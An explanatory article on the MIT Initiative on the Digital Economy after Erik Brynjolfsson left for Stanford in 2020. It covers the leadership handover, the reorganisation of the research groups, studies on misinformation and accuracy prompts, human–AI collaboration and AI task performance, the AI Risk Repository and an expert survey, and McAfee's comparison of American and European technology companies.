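# The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy after Erik Brynjolfsson's 2020 move to Stanford

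## The IDE under Brynjolfsson and the handover of 2020

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) is a research centre at MIT's business school, the Sloan School of Management. Its researchers study how digital technology, including artificial intelligence, changes companies, jobs and the wider economy. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson co-founded the IDE and directed it until the summer of 2020, when he moved to Stanford University to start the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a centre with a similar focus. Sinan Aral, a former doctoral student of Brynjolfsson's who studies social media, took over the IDE. Andrew McAfee, who had led the IDE alongside Brynjolfsson and written three books with him, stayed on as co-director.

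### Origins

The IDE grew out of an older centre at the same school. MIT Sloan opened the Center for eBusiness@MIT in 1999, and by early 2000 nearly 20 sponsors were paying it more than $4 million a year, according to MIT News' *Sloan School, Arthur Andersen launch lab*. The IT History Society lists it under its later name, the Center for Digital Business, and describes it as a research partnership with industry. Brynjolfsson also co-founded that centre, according to MIT Sloan (2020). When the IDE began, its model of companies supplying academics with money, data and business problems was therefore well over a decade old.

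Sources differ on whether the IDE began in 2013 or 2014. Wladawsky-Berger (2013), a blogger who became one of the IDE's outside fellows, wrote in February 2013 that MIT had "just launched" a university-wide initiative, organised by the Center for Digital Business. That July, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New MIT Sloan Initiative Targets the Digital Economy* (2013) presented it as a new effort of the business school. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2020 MIT IDE Annual Report* (2021) gives 2014 as the founding year. The 2013 plan probably took about a year to become a separate centre. In 2014, the speaker list in the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium's *Prof. Erik Brynjolfsson, PhD ‘91* still had the new initiative under the old centre's name.

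The idea behind the IDE came largely from *Race Against the Machine*, a short book that Brynjolfsson and McAfee published in October 2011. It argued that digital technology was making the economy richer while leaving many workers behind, because skills and organisations change more slowly than machines do. The announcement that Wladawsky-Berger quoted in 2013 described this as a paradox, with productivity, wealth and profits at record highs but the median American worker poorer than in 1997. The founders set out to analyse the change, teach it, and advise companies and governments on it. They did not claim to know how it would turn out. In December 2012 the Center for Digital Business had held a roundtable on where future jobs would come from, and Wladawsky-Berger summed up the answer as "we truly don't know".

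### Activities and funding

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy divides its work into research, convening (conferences and other meetings), education and fellowships, according to its *About Us* page. Its 2019 annual report, *Charting a new course for the digital era*, indicates the scale of each just before Brynjolfsson left. Researchers worked on more than three dozen projects that year, under four themes called pillars. More than 7,000 people attended the events, up from 2,215 in 2016. Many of them came for the Inclusive Innovation Challenge, a prize competition for organisations that use technology to widen economic opportunity.

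The main course for MIT students was the Analytics Lab, in which teams spent a semester on a problem and data that a company or public body provided. In 2019 it ran 30 projects, including one that helped the city of Dallas anticipate fires. The IDE also had 29 digital fellows from outside MIT that year, most of them professors at other universities, along with a Reuters reporter and a few business people.

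Companies, foundations and individuals paid for all this. At the back of its report for 2019, the IDE thanked about 30 companies, nine foundations (Ford, Rockefeller and Walmart among them) and about a dozen named individuals, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. The "roster of 27 supporters" cited in the same report refers only to corporate members.

Some sponsors funded research on particular subjects. Capgemini, a consulting firm, sponsored a survey by Neil Thompson of how 320 large companies innovate. Deutsche Bank sponsored a study of data strategy in banking. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on how automation displaces labour and how new tasks bring it back. The IDE's managers said openly that members "contributed significantly to our research agenda". The person who looked after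 the sponsors was among those who left in 2020, and a centre like this depends on that role almost as much as on its professors.

### Director and co-director

Brynjolfsson had joined the MIT Sloan faculty in 1990 and held a named chair there from 2001. He was among the first economists to measure how much information technology adds to productivity. McAfee was a principal research scientist, not a professor. The public knew them mostly as a pair. After *Race Against the Machine* they wrote *The Second Machine Age* (2014), a New York Times bestseller, and *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017), which they also turned into a course for executives. In 2019 they shared eighth place in the Thinkers50 ranking of management thinkers.

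People at MIT evidently used the IDE's leadership titles loosely. The staff pages in the IDE's *Leading the Conversation* (2017), a review of 2016, and in its 2019 report list Brynjolfsson as Director and McAfee as Co-Director. But a note in the 2019 report about an event in San Francisco calls both men "co-directors", as does the MIT Alumni Association's *Making Innovation Inclusive*. The IDE's *The Truth About False News* (2018) calls Aral, who then led one research pillar, a "co-lead" of the whole IDE.

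Neither annual report lists separate duties for the director and co-director. Brynjolfsson headed the pillar on productivity, employment and inequality, and McAfee headed the one on new business models. Brynjolfsson also ran the Analytics Lab and, as IDE director, spoke to a committee of the US House of Representatives in September 2019 on AI and the future of work. When he resigned, MIT Sloan appointed a new director and kept McAfee as co-director, which is the clearest evidence that the director ranked first.

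### The announcements of 2020

Stanford announced on 24 February 2020 that Brynjolfsson would arrive in July as a senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which was to house his new lab. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) gave him a second senior fellowship, in economic growth. He would also hold secondary appointments as a professor "by courtesy" in the economics department and the business school.

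Brynjolfsson gave two reasons for the move in Stanford HAI's *Erik Brynjolfsson to Join Stanford Faculty* (2020). The chance to lead the Digital Economy Lab was "a huge part of what attracted me to Stanford". He also called Stanford and Silicon Valley the epicentre of the technological revolution he studied, and he had been flying there more and more often to meet the people behind it. The Stanford Daily's *Digital Economy Lab to join Stanford HAI Institute* (2020) included collaboration with Stanford economists among his motives. Stanford HAI listed four with whom he had already written papers: Paul Milgrom, Timothy Bresnahan, Brad Larsen and Nicholas Bloom.

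Neither university's announcement supports reading Brynjolfsson's departure as a criticism of MIT, though founders do not often leave a growing centre. He thanked MIT for its "strong support" of his research and teaching, but departing professors usually say something similar, so the thanks prove little either way. Running a lab cannot have been Stanford's whole attraction, because he already ran one at MIT. By his own account the new lab's location made the difference, and perhaps so did the AI institute around it.

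On 4 March 2020, nine days after Stanford's announcement, MIT Sloan named Aral as the next director, effective 1 July. The dean, David Schmittlein, said that the IDE was "in good hands". The school promised more work on social networks, online experiments, labour markets, platforms, AI and the future of work. It singled out fake news and the search for a "market for truth" that would reward accuracy in news and advertising. The list did not include productivity, Brynjolfsson's own subject.

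### Sinan Aral

Aral was an inside choice. He had taken his PhD at MIT under Brynjolfsson, at the time of the Center for Digital Business, and by his own account had known the IDE's executive staff for nearly twenty years. He held a joint appointment in information technology and marketing at MIT Sloan. Since the IDE began, he had led its pillar on social analytics and experimentation. He also organised its annual Conference on Digital Experimentation, for researchers who run large randomised trials online. His book on social media, *The Hype Machine*, was due that September.

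Aral was best known for *The spread of true and false news online*, a study he wrote with Soroush Vosoughi and Deb Roy of the MIT Media Lab, which made the cover of the journal *Science* in March 2018. They started with claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated, and searched Twitter for replies that linked to one of the fact-checks. From each reply they worked back to the original tweet and collected every retweet that followed. They called each unbroken chain of retweets a cascade. The data covered about 126,000 cascades between 2006 and 2017, involving some 3 million people.

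False stories travelled farther and faster than true ones in every category, and political falsehoods did so most of all. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and following of the account that started the chain. Automated accounts did not explain the gap, since they sped up true and false news equally. Vosoughi and colleagues favoured novelty as the explanation, because false stories differed more than true ones from the tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, but they did not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

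The study covers only claims that a fact-checker thought worth checking, so it does not show how ordinary news spreads. A later reanalysis also narrowed one of its findings. According to Stanford News (2021), Jonas Juul of Cornell and Johan Ugander of Stanford compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people and could not tell them apart by shape. On that evidence, false stories do not form longer chains than true stories with the same reach, or otherwise spread in a distinct pattern, though the finding that they reach more people still holds.

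Aral and Brynjolfsson both worked with large data sets from the digital economy but used them to study different questions. Aral's best-known work was a very large observational study of behaviour on a social platform, while Brynjolfsson's was in the economics of productivity.

### Who stayed and who left

On 5 March 2020 the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Professor Sinan Aral Named IDE Director* (2020) said that McAfee would remain and that "the staff and research teams are unchanged". Taken literally, the quoted claim was already untrue, because Brynjolfsson headed one of the four pillars. It may have been accurate about everyone else in March, but it no longer was by July.

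The most important departure was Christie Ko, the IDE's associate director since at least 2016. According to Stanford HAI's *Christie Ko*, she handled corporate fundraising, events and communications there and oversaw the research portfolio. In July 2020 she became executive director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the senior manager under Brynjolfsson, and she still holds the post. Sarah Bana, a postdoctoral researcher at the IDE in 2019, was also working at the Stanford lab by that July.

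At least one project also moved to Stanford. At the end of its 2019 report, the IDE promised that in 2020 it would launch an index based on GDP-B, a proposed measure of economic output that counts the benefit people get from free digital goods. By July 2020, The Stanford Daily was describing GDP-B as one of Brynjolfsson's core projects at Stanford. The new lab's other early subjects, automation and remote work, would also have fitted his old pillar at the IDE.

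The lab held its public launch online on 27 October 2020. Stanford HAI's *What Does the Future of Work Look Like?* (2020) lists Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Eric Schmidt as participants. Both had sat on the IDE's advisory board. Another IDE manager, the assistant director Susan Young, works at the Stanford lab today. She does not belong in the count for 2020 because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Susan Young* lists a post at a different MIT lab between the two jobs.

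MIT filled Ko's position from within, making Devin Cook associate director. Cook had co-founded the Inclusive Innovation Challenge and run it as executive producer, but that job was ending because the IDE was handing the competition over to MIT Solve, a university-wide programme with a similar purpose. She already knew the sponsors and the events. Like Ko, she reported to David Verrill, the executive director, who stayed until he retired in 2026.

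## From four research pillars to six research groups, 2020 to 2022

In 2019 the IDE still organised its research under four pillars. Brynjolfsson headed Productivity, Employment and Inequality, which covered how institutions, organisations and skills could keep up with digital innovation. McAfee headed New Digital Business Models, which covered how entrepreneurs could introduce such models faster and in ways that benefit everyone. Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a data scientist at the MIT Media Lab, headed Big Data and Information Privacy, which covered the uses of very detailed, real-time data. Aral's pillar, Social Analytics and Digital Experimentation, covered the effects of new technology and new forms of social contact on productivity, consumer demand, political mobilisation and public health.

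The IDE replaced its four pillars with six research groups at its annual conference in May 2020, after MIT had named Aral director but before he took over. McAfee and Pentland, the "familiar rock stars", each got a group, and four "rising stars" got the others. Of those four, Renée Richardson Gosline, David Rand and Dean Eckles were already on the IDE's list of researchers in 2019, but the labour economist John Horton was not.

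### The six groups

Two of the groups dealt with social media. Rand led Misinformation and Fake News, which combined psychology and behavioural economics to study why people believe and share false stories. Eckles, a former Facebook scientist, led Social Networks and Digital Experimentation. He worked on methods for establishing cause and effect in networks, which is hard because a change shown to one user can also affect that user's friends.

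Two more groups dealt with artificial intelligence, a term that had not appeared in any pillar's name. Verrill presented them together in *New IDE Research to Focus on AI Privacy, Bias, Inequality, and Trust*. Gosline's group, The Human/AI Interface, studied when people trust algorithms and how the two can learn from each other. Pentland's group, Data-Driven Societies, built and tested software and legal arrangements for using data to benefit citizens as well as companies and governments.

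Horton had been chief economist of oDesk, an online market for freelance work, and his group studied online marketplaces and labour economics. McAfee named his group Tech for Good. It studied how technology has made people richer while using fewer natural resources, as he had argued in his 2019 book *More from Less*.

The table pairs each pillar with the nearest group of 2020. The pairings go by subject and leadership and are not official.

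| Pillar in 2019 | Nearest group in 2020 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, Employment and Inequality (Brynjolfsson) | Online Marketplaces and Labor Economics (Horton), in part | Labour markets stayed; productivity had no group |
| New Digital Business Models (McAfee) | Tech for Good (McAfee) | Same head, different subject |
| Big Data and Information Privacy (Pentland) | Data-Driven Societies (Pentland) | Same head, more emphasis on AI |
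| Social Analytics and Digital Experimentation (Aral) | Social Networks and Digital Experimentation (Eckles); Misinformation and Fake News (Rand) | One pillar became two groups |
| None | The Human/AI Interface (Gosline) | New subject |

Aral's old subject gained the most from the change, although he did not head a group. The pandemic pushed the IDE in the same direction. Its researchers spent much of 2020 on the pandemic, using data from Facebook and other companies to advise on how to slow infections and reopen the economy. Verrill wrote in *Achievement awards are a beacon in a year of tech turmoil* that the pandemic and related misinformation dominated the research agenda in 2021. The IDE might well have had a similar programme that year under a director with other interests.

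### What became of the productivity pillar

None of the six groups took over all of Brynjolfsson's subject, although the plan MIT Sloan (2020) announced in March had kept the future of work and labour markets on the agenda.

Horton's group took on most of that, and its changing name suggests how the emphasis moved. Verrill had called it "Online Marketplaces". In a brochure of February 2022, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2022) listed it as "AI, Labor Economics & Marketplaces", and by that December it was "AI, Marketplaces and Labor Markets". But Horton's field, the design of job markets, was narrower than Brynjolfsson's, which covered how much technology adds to a country's output and who gains from it.

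Research on those larger questions had never depended entirely on Brynjolfsson. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who study automation and jobs, were on the IDE's list of researchers in 2019 but belonged to MIT's economics department. Others were leaving anyway, including Daniela Scur, a postdoctoral associate who already had a post at Cornell. She used Brazilian employment records to study how well-managed firms hire and keep productive workers.

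Neil Thompson came closest of anyone at the IDE to filling the gap Brynjolfsson left. According to the IDE's page *Neil Thompson*, he founded his own research team, MIT FutureTech, in 2019, before Brynjolfsson's move. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a grant of $550,688 that Open Philanthropy recommended for Thompson's research at MIT, some of it on how better algorithms affect economic growth. The grant dates from no later than October 2021, when Thompson still had no IDE group of his own.

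The IDE created a group for Thompson in 2022. Its February brochure still lists six groups, none of them his. On 22 December, Verrill (2022) announced in *IDE 2022* that there were now eight research themes. One addition was Thompson's "Technologies that Create Prosperity". Aral was to lead the other, on Web3, a proposed version of the internet built on blockchains. Verrill promised more details in the new year, so Thompson's group probably did little under that name before 2023. The *2023 MIT IDE Annual Report* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) confirms that all eight groups were active in 2023. So for about two and a half years, the IDE had no group whose name suggested economic growth or productivity, although Thompson was working on both.

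### Prompting people to think about accuracy

Rand's research on "accuracy prompts" is a good example of the new agenda, though he began it well before the reorganisation. He, Eckles and four co-authors submitted their main paper to *Nature* in early March 2020, two months before either man led a group.

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) considered three reasons why people share false news. People may believe it, care more about their political side than about the truth, or not stop to think about accuracy. To distinguish between these reasons, the researchers first showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines taken from social media, half of them false. They randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it.

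People rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only 6 points more willing to share them. They were 19 points more willing to share headlines that suited their politics than headlines that didn't. About 16% of Republicans believed a false headline about the arrest of more than 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests, but 51% would have considered sharing it.

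For the prompt, half of the participants in the next experiments rated the accuracy of one unrelated, non-political headline before deciding what to share. According to Dizikes (2021), in *On social media, most people do care about accurate news*, people who had not seen the prompt said they were likely to share 33% of true stories and 28% of false ones, compared with 34% and 22% for those who had seen it. In a further experiment, some people rated how funny a headline was instead, and this made no difference. The effect therefore seems to come from thinking about accuracy, and not just from answering a question first.

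In another experiment, with 710 people, one group had to judge whether each headline was true before deciding whether to share it, and a control group did not. Pennycook and colleagues attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to confusion and 16% to people who knew the headlines were false. The figure for inattention may be too high, because someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false might decline to share it to avoid looking inconsistent.

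These were all statements about what people would do. For the field experiment, the team chose 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart and Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Bot accounts sent them private messages asking how accurate a single non-political headline was. The researchers staggered the messages to compare users who had just received one with users who were still waiting. They then used fact-checkers' ratings to score the news sites that users linked to over the next 24 hours. Infowars scored 0.02, Fox News 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93. The users' average before the message was 0.34.

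After the message, users shared links to somewhat better sites. The British Psychological Society, summarising an earlier version of the study with 5,482 users, called the effects "small but significant". The experiment does not show whether the improvement lasted beyond a day, or whether the message would work on people who share unreliable left-leaning sites.

Later tests mostly confirmed that accuracy prompts work, but the effect was modest. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled all 20 of their group's survey experiments from 2017 to 2020, including the unpublished ones, with 26,863 participants. Prompts cut people's willingness to share false headlines by 10% and had no clear effect on true ones. The gap between the two grew by 72%, but it was small to begin with. Prompts worked better on Amazon's Mechanical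 Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, than in more representative samples.

An outside team, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, repeated an earlier study by Pennycook and others, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, in which a prompt had nearly tripled the gap between sharing true and false headlines. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021) reported no effect with the team's first 701 participants. The team then recruited 882 more, and the combined data showed a small effect. This is weak support for the original finding, because collecting more data after a failed test raises the chance of a false positive.

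The largest test took place on the platforms. *Reducing Misinformation Sharing with Accuracy Prompts* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reported two sets of experiments with advertisements that reminded people to think about accuracy. A team that included Meta employees ran the first in early 2023 on 33 million Facebook users. In the hour after the first advertisement was due to appear, 1.8% fewer people shared misinformation in the group assigned to see it than in the control group. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the reduction was 2.6%.

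Academic researchers, including Rand and Eckles, had run the second set on Twitter in late 2021 and early 2022. They showed users about three video advertisements a day for eight days. The users they targeted shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only 60% of the targeted users saw the advertisements, and Lin and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 6.3% if all of them had.

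These percentages are well below those from the surveys, and the Facebook result covers a single hour. But a platform can show such messages without deciding which posts are false. Lin and colleagues recommend the messages as a supplement to fact-checking, which seems about right for an effect of this size.

### The innovation prize, events and student projects

The Inclusive Innovation Challenge, the IDE's prize competition, left in the same year as Brynjolfsson, who had helped to create it. The dates give little reason to connect the two departures. MIT News' *MIT Inclusive Innovation Challenge drives a more equitable economy* announced the competition's move to MIT Solve on 23 December 2019, two months before Stanford announced his appointment. He may already have been talking to Stanford by then, but Cook, in *MIT Inclusive Innovation Challenge Transitioning to MIT Solve*, said the competition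 was moving because her small team wanted to increase its impact and Solve could bring more resources. The competition had by then awarded $5 million to 160 organisations.

The prize's departure complicates any comparison of the IDE's activity before and after the handover. The IDE counted more than 7,000 people at its events in 2019, including seven events for the prize, and more than 4,000 in 2020. Cook said more than 4,000 people attended 14 of the prize's celebrations in total, so if they were all of similar size, about 2,000 of the people in the 2019 count came for the prize. The 2019 count also leaves out thousands who watched by live stream, whereas the pandemic moved the IDE's events online in 2020. The fall in attendance is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of changing directors.

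The Analytics Lab, the IDE's course for MIT students, which Brynjolfsson taught until 2020, went from 30 projects in 2019 to 23 in 2020. This drop is uncertain because the IDE's report for 2019 gives 30 projects in one place and 23 teams at the final presentations in another, so the figures for the two years may not count the same thing. The 2020 figure is also above the average of about 18 projects a year, based on the report's total of 110 since 2014.

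Attendance rose sharply in 2021, when the IDE held its first Social Media Summit online. Verrill counted more than 18,000 viewers, and the 2022 brochure gives the figure as more than 20,000. Either number is over twice the attendance at all the IDE's events in 2019, but watching a free video stream takes much less effort than travelling to Cambridge. Aral's Conference on Digital Experimentation, a fairer comparison, grew from more than 200 participants in 2019 to more than 350 in 2022.

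## Aral, McAfee and the turn to AI research, 2023 to 2026

In July 2026, *About Our Corporate Partnerships*, the IDE's page for prospective sponsors, listed eight active research groups. Five had AI in their names, up from one of six in 2020. The table compares the 2026 list with the seven groups in the *IDE Digital Brochure* of September 2025.

| Head | Group in September 2025 | Group in July 2026 |
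|---|---|---|
| Sinan Aral | Generative AI and Decentralization | Applied AI |
| John Horton | AI, Labor Economics & Marketplaces | AI, Marketplaces, and Labor Economics |
| Renée Richardson Gosline | Human-First AI | Human-First AI |
| Neil Thompson | AI, Quantum and Beyond | AI, Quantum and Beyond |
| Andrew McAfee | Accelerated Organizations | Technology-Driven Organizations and Digital Culture |
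| Dean Eckles | Social Networks & Digital Experimentation | New Data and Analytics |
| David Rand | Misinformation & Fake News | Not listed |
| Alessandro Acquisti | None | Data, Markets and Privacy |
| Eric So | None | AI in Financial Markets and Decision-Making |

Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy, came to MIT from Carnegie Mellon University in July 2025. At the end of October, Krass (2025) called Acquisti's group the IDE's newest in *Research Group Probes the Challenges of Digital Privacy*. The group led by So, a professor at MIT Sloan, therefore probably started after that.

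Seven of the eight groups presented at the members' conference on 1 April 2026, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference* (2026). Eckles's group did not present, but it was still on the list of groups in July under its new name.

Rand had moved to Cornell University by November 2025, when KADOKAWA Technology Review's *David Rand* introduced him as a professor there. In August 2026, his staff page, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *David Rand*, still listed him as misinformation group leader. But the newest publication featured on the page was from November 2024, and the group was missing from the July list, so it probably exists only in name.

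Pentland headed a group called Building a Distributed Economy in November 2024, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Group Leaders*, but the brochure from ten months later listed no group under him. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Sandy Pentland* lists him as lead faculty there and as a professor at MIT. The IDE seems to have let both groups lapse without appointing new heads.

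Aral's group continued its research on unreliable information but shifted from social media to AI search engines. At the conference, Rui Zuo presented an analysis of 24,000 Google searches, in which the AI-written summaries drew on a narrower range of sources than the ordinary results and on more sources with low credibility. Haiwen Li described an experiment with nearly 5,000 American adults, who trusted the same answer less when it was labeled as AI-written. Adding citations raised their trust whether or not the citations were accurate.

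Aral's and Thompson's groups gave 10 of the 17 research talks described in the conference report. The IDE had also added a second student course, the GenAI Lab. In November 2024 it held its first conference on generative AI in business, for more than 300 people.

### Matching AI agents to personalities

Aral's own talk was about an experiment he had run with Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) tested whether people produce better work with an AI agent whose manner suits their own.

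In October 2024 they recruited 1,258 Americans online and measured each person's "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with ten questions. Each participant then spent 40 minutes writing advertisements for a think tank's year-end report with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent's instructions described it as high or low on each of the same five traits, chosen at random. The two worked on a shared screen, where both could edit the text and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit the result. Participants did not learn until afterwards whether their partner was a human or a machine.

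These pairs produced 7,266 advertisements. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the text, the picture and how likely they were to click, each on a seven-point scale.

The largest effect involved extraverts, for whom switching the agent from low to high conscientiousness was worse than for introverts by 0.39 standard deviations of rated quality. The equivalent figure was 0.29 for conscientious people with an agreeable agent and 0.26 for neurotic people with a conscientious one. Ju and Aral scaled the human traits from 0 to 1, so these figures compare people at opposite extremes, and the difference would be smaller for most pairs of people.

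Extraverts wrote better text with extraverted agents, and conscientious people did better with conscientious ones. But neither similarity nor contrast explained the whole pattern, and Ju and Aral concede that they could not have fully predicted which pairings would work. A company that wanted to use the idea would therefore have to run its own tests. Chat logs from the three worst pairings show that the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more, so excessive compliance may partly explain the poor results.

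In early 2025 Ju and Aral used the social network X to test a sample of 1,152 of the advertisements. A one-standard-deviation increase in rated text quality was associated with a 7.0% higher click-through rate, and the same increase in picture quality with a 3.9% lower cost per click. They calculated from this that the largest pairing effect was worth about 2.7% more clicks. That figure is the product of two separate estimates, not a measured difference in clicks between pairings.

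The personality instructions changed the agents' language only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations, so their larger effect on the advertisements is a little surprising. The experiment covered only one marketing task, one short session and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which was well out of date by the time Aral presented the results. The general idea may well hold for newer models, but Ju and Aral do not expect the particular pairings to carry over unchanged.

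At the conference, Aral added that the best agents for men were the worst for women. In the paper, he and Ju single out differences by experience with AI, employment status and country of origin, and call the last two exploratory.

### Which job tasks language models can do

Thompson's study of automation is the work in the IDE's recent programme closest to Brynjolfsson's old subject. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked how well language models do ordinary work tasks, and whether progress arrives as a "crashing wave", with models suddenly mastering a narrow set of tasks, or as a "rising tide" across many tasks at once.

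The researchers, all at MIT FutureTech, started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out those on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. By July 2026 the team had 60,845 usable scores, covering 6,648 tasks.

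Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7. Just under half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study left out the purely physical tasks.

To see how success depends on the length of a task, Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

P(success) = Λ(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T)

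Here T is the number of minutes the task takes a person, and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The curve gives a success rate of about 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found a slope four times as steep (−1.08 instead of −0.27) on software and research tasks. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference in slope. They think it more likely that the tasks differ, since METR's usually have a definite right answer.

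Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is the evidence for a rising tide. The best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, the best models would succeed on most tasks in the sample 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, with success again meaning a usable answer. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound because they expect computing power to grow more slowly and algorithms to improve more slowly. They had no models from 2026 to check that expectation.

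The 60% figure applies only to tasks that the researchers had already selected as suitable for language models, and each example contained all the information needed to complete it. A real employee often has to find that information first or ask a colleague for it. But the models had to answer in at most 700 words of text, so the results leave out what newer AI agents can do by opening files and operating software. The study also doesn't measure whether employers will pay to install the models. Funding came from an unnamed technology company and from Open Philanthropy, which had recommended the earlier grant for Thompson's research.

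### The AI Risk Repository and the survey of experts

Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT FutureTech, leads work on the AI Risk Repository, a public database of ways AI might cause harm. He and his colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The risks include discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. MIT Sloan describes two companion tools: a map of AI governance and a tracker that links the risks to more than 1,400 reported incidents. The repository had received 250,000 visitors by April 2026.

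A catalogue of this kind lists the risks people worry about, but not how likely or serious each one is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 categories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

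For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and another assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

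| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI "races") | 16.6% | 7% |

With business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with countermeasures, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

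These percentages are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is fairly low. Saeri and colleagues note that an earlier forecasting tournament, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The experts are also specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and those most worried may have been the most likely to take part. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The averages cannot be added together because one disaster could belong to several categories.

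The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order is not very firm either. The experts agreed much more about responsibility, most of which they assigned to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. They did not assess which countermeasures would work.

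Commonwealth Bank of Australia, an IDE member organisation, paid for the survey and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence data collection or analysis. The bank also worked with Gosline's group on field experiments in which people had to explain why they were following an AI recommendation before acting on it. Gosline reported that this reduced uncritical reliance without slowing people down much. Both arrangements resemble the sponsored projects of 2019.

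### McAfee, company culture and the comparison with Europe

McAfee has kept a research group throughout, but its subject has changed more than any other group's. He moved from digital business models in 2019 to Tech for Good in 2020, and by November 2024 he headed Technology-Driven Organizations and Digital Culture. The latest theme comes from his 2023 book *The Geek Way*, which attributes the success of Silicon Valley companies to four norms: speed, ownership, science and openness. At the 2026 conference he argued that AI now forces companies in every industry to work this way.

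As part of his evidence, he compared American and European public companies that were less than 50 years old, worth at least $10 billion, and started "from scratch", which excludes mergers and spin-offs. At the end of 2025, the United States had 252, worth $35.26 trillion in total, and the European Union had 22, worth $0.56 trillion.

McAfee (2025) had used an earlier version of these figures in *US v EU in Tech* to argue for changes in EU policy. He wrote that public spending on research in the EU is within 20% of the American level, but venture capital investment is only about a fifth as large. He argued that investment would come if Europe made it easier to build valuable technology companies, and he wanted the EU to do this by rolling back "burdensome tech regulation", from its data protection law, the GDPR, to the AI Act.

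The gap is real, but regulation is a doubtful explanation for most of it. In a December 2024 essay on the CUNY Graduate Center's website, the economist Paul Krugman pointed out that America's technology giants come from a small part of the country, mainly Silicon Valley, with two from Seattle. Most other states are under the same federal law and have produced no similar companies. The timing also counts against McAfee's explanation, because the GDPR took effect in 2018, when Google and Amazon were already among the largest companies in the world.

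Research that Acquisti presented at the same conference as McAfee also casts doubt on the broad claim that privacy rules stifle business. He compared European and American news sites before and after the GDPR and found no significant difference in the quantity or quality of what they published. This is only one industry, and an established publisher's output is weak evidence of whether investors will back a new company.

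Readers often raise a narrower objection, that McAfee left out ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, as a European success. He replied that ASML began as a merger and so falls outside the definition, which he took from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. ASML in fact began in 1984 as a joint venture between two established companies, Philips and ASM International. It is probably still excluded, but the case shows how much the count depends on the definition. Against Krugman, McAfee could argue that Europe needs its own Silicon Valley and that regulation makes one harder to start, a plausible but weaker claim. He was still making the general case in March 2026, when the Niskanen Center (2026) interviewed him about political barriers to innovation in the United States and western Europe.

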